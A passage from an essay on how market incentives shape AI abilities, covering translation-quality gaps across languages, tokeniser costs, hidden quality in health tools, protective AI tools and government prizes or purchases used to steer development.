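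Customer spending has led to useful substitutes for memory faster than it has led to a model that keeps learning. Funding can draw researchers to a problem without ensuring that they know how to solve it, and continual learning may simply be much harder.

### Languages with few paying users

Comparing languages is a good way to test for gaps between users because researchers can give a model the same task in each language. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) sorted about 2,500 languages by how much digital material they have. Only seven, including Spanish, were in the top class, while 2,191 had almost none. All the models tested were more accurate about the structure of languages with a larger digital presence.

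The best evidence on change over time comes from Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*. They tested 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, on 30 languages in three groups of ten. Each model translated English sentences into another language, then translated the results back. Three other models compared the final version with the original and scored how much meaning survived. All languages could therefore be tested on the same sentences, and the judges needed to understand only English. On a sample of 300 translations, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of professional human annotators.

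On a scale from 0 to 1, German averaged 0.88 across all the models, while Fijian averaged 0.29 and Quechua 0.30. But the gap between the ten languages with the most digital support and the ten with the least shrank from 0.49 to 0.34 in about two years. From the oldest models to the newest, the average for the least-supported ten rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the best-supported ten rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models scored about 0.74 on the least-supported languages.

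These figures may overstate the models' ability, because a model can make an error when translating a text and happen to reverse it when translating back. Burkert and colleagues also left out languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish, which probably excluded some of the languages that models handle worst. They work for RWS, which sells language services and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though it is not obvious which result would benefit the company. The set includes few models from before 2025, so the starting averages are less certain than the recent ones.

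Switching models helps some users. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) used a similar method and found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 out of 100 for well-supported languages and 79.4 for poorly supported ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 for poorly supported languages. A Fijian speaker who chose a weaker model would face the gap between models as well as the gap between languages.

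Translation results may overstate the language gap for people who only want a model to understand them. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages, then asked questions about it. Scores in the other languages averaged 0.077 lower than in English on a scale from 0 to 1, with larger gaps for languages with fewer digital resources. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which covers seven tasks in 14 African languages, also found that translating into those languages was notably harder than the other tasks. But models' understanding is also unreliable in some languages. In a study of 101 languages, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that models' grammatical knowledge was close to chance in those with the fewest resources.

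### Whether money or data explains the language gap

Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a language's translation score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use for training. English makes up 41% of the collection and Fijian about 0.0001%. The amount of training data therefore accounts for much of the difference in translation quality between languages, regardless of who is willing to pay for better translation.

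The number of speakers is a weak guide to how well a language is supported. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but is in the least-supported group, because people in the Philippines write mostly in English online. Indonesian has about 200 million speakers and a larger share of Common Crawl than Korean, which has 80 million. Yet Korean is one of the languages for which every major developer does special post-training and testing, and Indonesian is not. South Korea's greater wealth would explain this difference, although Burkert and colleagues do not give a reason for it.

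Maltese is the most encouraging exception. It has one of the smallest shares of web text in the study but scored about 0.74. The researchers credit carefully prepared translations and long-term institutional support, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union. EU bodies translate laws into Maltese for legal reasons, and AI developers can use those translations without paying for them.

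People who get worse results in their language can also pay more for them. Developers usually charge by the token, and tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, often break text in unfamiliar languages into smaller pieces. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that Swahili takes between 1.3 and 2.0 times as many tokens as English, depending on the model. Amharic, which has its own script, takes 2.5 times as many with Google's Gemma 4 and 7.4 times as many with one of OpenAI's tokenisers. At the same price per token, a job that costs $1 in English would cost more than $7 in Amharic with that OpenAI tokeniser. Less text would also fit into each request.

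### Why a useful ability may not pay

Markets may underpay for an ability because its users have little money, because much of the benefit goes to people who do not buy it, or because buyers cannot judge its quality. A worked example with invented numbers can distinguish these causes.

Suppose a million people speak a language in which no model gives reliable health advice. A developer could build a careful model for $3 million, testing it with local doctors, or a rough one for $0.5 million. If users could tell the difference, each would pay $2 for the careful model and $1 for the rough one. The careful model would lose $1 million and the rough one would earn $0.5 million, so the developer would build the rough one.

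If the same people had more money and would pay three times as much for either version, the careful version would become the more profitable one. But if they could not tell the versions apart, they might assume they were getting the rough one and pay only its price for either.

| Users | Profit from careful version | Profit from rough version |
|---|---|---|
| Little money, can judge quality | −$1.0 million | $0.5 million |
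| Three times the money, can judge quality | $3.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Three times the money, cannot judge quality | $0 | $2.5 million |

Now suppose the careful version also catches infections early, which saves other people $4 million. Together with the original users' $2 million, that exceeds its cost by $3 million, but the developer still loses money because those other people pay nothing. If a health ministry paid the developer more than $1.5 million, the careful version would be the more profitable one.

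General progress could make this payment unnecessary. If a better general-purpose model cut the cost of the careful version to $1 million, the developer would make a $1 million profit selling that version to users who could judge its quality, twice the profit from the rough one. One model can thus serve small markets that would never support their own product. But users who couldn't judge quality would still pay only $1 million for either version, so the developer would still prefer to sell them the rough one. Cheaper development solves the problem of small or poor markets more easily than the problem of hidden quality.

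Hidden quality is probably a common problem. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a neural network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions. A clinic that looked only at the accuracy figure would not have discovered this flaw.

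A model's confidence could help users spot doubtful answers, but it is a less reliable signal in some languages than in others. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. It measured how often a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%, and the figure was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages.

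Grimbly then considered a service that passes its least confident answers to a person. To make no more errors than it does when it answers every question in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions itself. This may be partly because the models found the questions harder in these languages. When Grimbly compared the African-language results with only the hardest English questions, the difference in confidence almost disappeared. Whatever the cause, people who use these models in African languages get more wrong answers and less warning about which ones are wrong. Grimbly tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better.

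### Protective abilities

Some abilities would benefit nearly everyone, including people who never buy an AI product. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI tools with such abilities could help people avoid existential catastrophes, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Its examples include forecasting new dangers, checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty, and screening for the ingredients of a pandemic virus.

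Forethought expects markets to supply many valuable tools soon after they become possible, but adds that "the market has gaps, and needs time to work". It thinks outside effort might bring the most profitable tools forward by only weeks or months, and less profitable ones by many months or even years.

A few months can matter if one ability protects people against another. Suppose that in 24 months AI becomes able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that reliable screening arrives in 27. Speeding up the screening by four months would put it in place one month before the danger instead of three months after, while hardly changing the total amount of AI progress.

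General progress may supply many of these tools, because they draw on the same skills as profitable products. A model that is good at research in general should also be good at AI safety research. Companies already pay for information security, which is on Forethought's list, because break-ins harm them directly. The case for special effort is much stronger for tools that mostly benefit people other than the buyer, such as pandemic monitoring. It is also stronger for work that is hard to check, such as philosophy, another of Forethought's examples.

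This argument rests on incentives, and Forethought does not measure how far protective abilities have lagged behind profitable ones. Forethought also warns that better coordination could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people make credible threats. Effort on protective tools might also speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers that some applications, such as automated negotiation, seem peripheral to core AI progress.

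Forethought's proposals would change what developers can easily train. People could collect examples of good work in a neglected field, create tests for it, or persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for it. People could also build the surrounding software and win over users in advance, so that institutions can adopt a tool as soon as the underlying model is good enough.

### Proposals to steer development

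Economists have made similar proposals for a different reason. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that developers put too much effort into AI that replaces workers and too little into AI that creates new tasks for them. Their explanation for this imbalance builds on the idea that expected profit directs invention.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when it is worth changing the direction of innovation. In their model, an invention is better for workers if it makes their labour more useful and if the goods it affects need a lot of labour to produce. Its value also depends on how well paid the affected workers are. The 2021 version of the paper gives assistants that make people more productive as an example. Steering brings larger benefits where social safety nets work badly, because a government that can easily compensate the losers has less need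 to prevent their losses.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering first rise and then fall, until redistribution becomes the better policy. Any steering that continues should then aim more at people's well-being than at their productivity. The abilities in the health example would still be worth steering toward for that reason, even if they created no jobs.

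Governments and charities can encourage developers to build a missing ability by buying it, as the health ministry does in the example, by offering a prize for it, or by publishing a shared test that makes developers' failures visible. A test also helps with buying and prizes, since neither a ministry nor a prize committee should pay for quality it cannot measure.

Prizes can attract effort. ARC Prize (2024) offered $1 million for progress on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and received 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. The best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5%, and the organisers knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles. The organisers have an interest in presenting the contest as a success, and nobody knows how fast scores would have risen without it. Still, $1 million is a small sum for changing the priorities of that many companies.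 Companies now fund tests too. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a Google contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of five mental abilities that existing tests cover poorly.

The main objection to steering is that governments also choose badly. Officials know less than developers about what is technically possible, companies lobby them, and a failed programme may survive because it employs people. In the Fifth Generation project, for example, which began in 1982, Japan's government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers designed for logical inference, but ordinary computers improved faster and the project had little commercial success.

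The US military's research agency, DARPA, had better results with a prize for driverless vehicles. In 2004 no entry covered eight miles of a desert course of about 140 miles. The following year, five vehicles finished a similar course. Engineers from the contest later joined the Google project that became Waymo. DARPA specified what a vehicle had to do and left the method to the teams, whereas Japan's project committed to a particular kind of computer. These two cases suggest, though they cannot prove, that governments are more likely to succeed when they choose a goal than when they choose a technology.

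Even a well-chosen goal can reward narrow competence. Developers who train a model for a test of health advice in Fijian may produce one that answers the test's questions but fails on questions from patients. Burkert and colleagues keep their test sentences private so that developers cannot train on them. A health ministry would need to keep its questions private too, and pay doctors who speak Fijian to check the answers.
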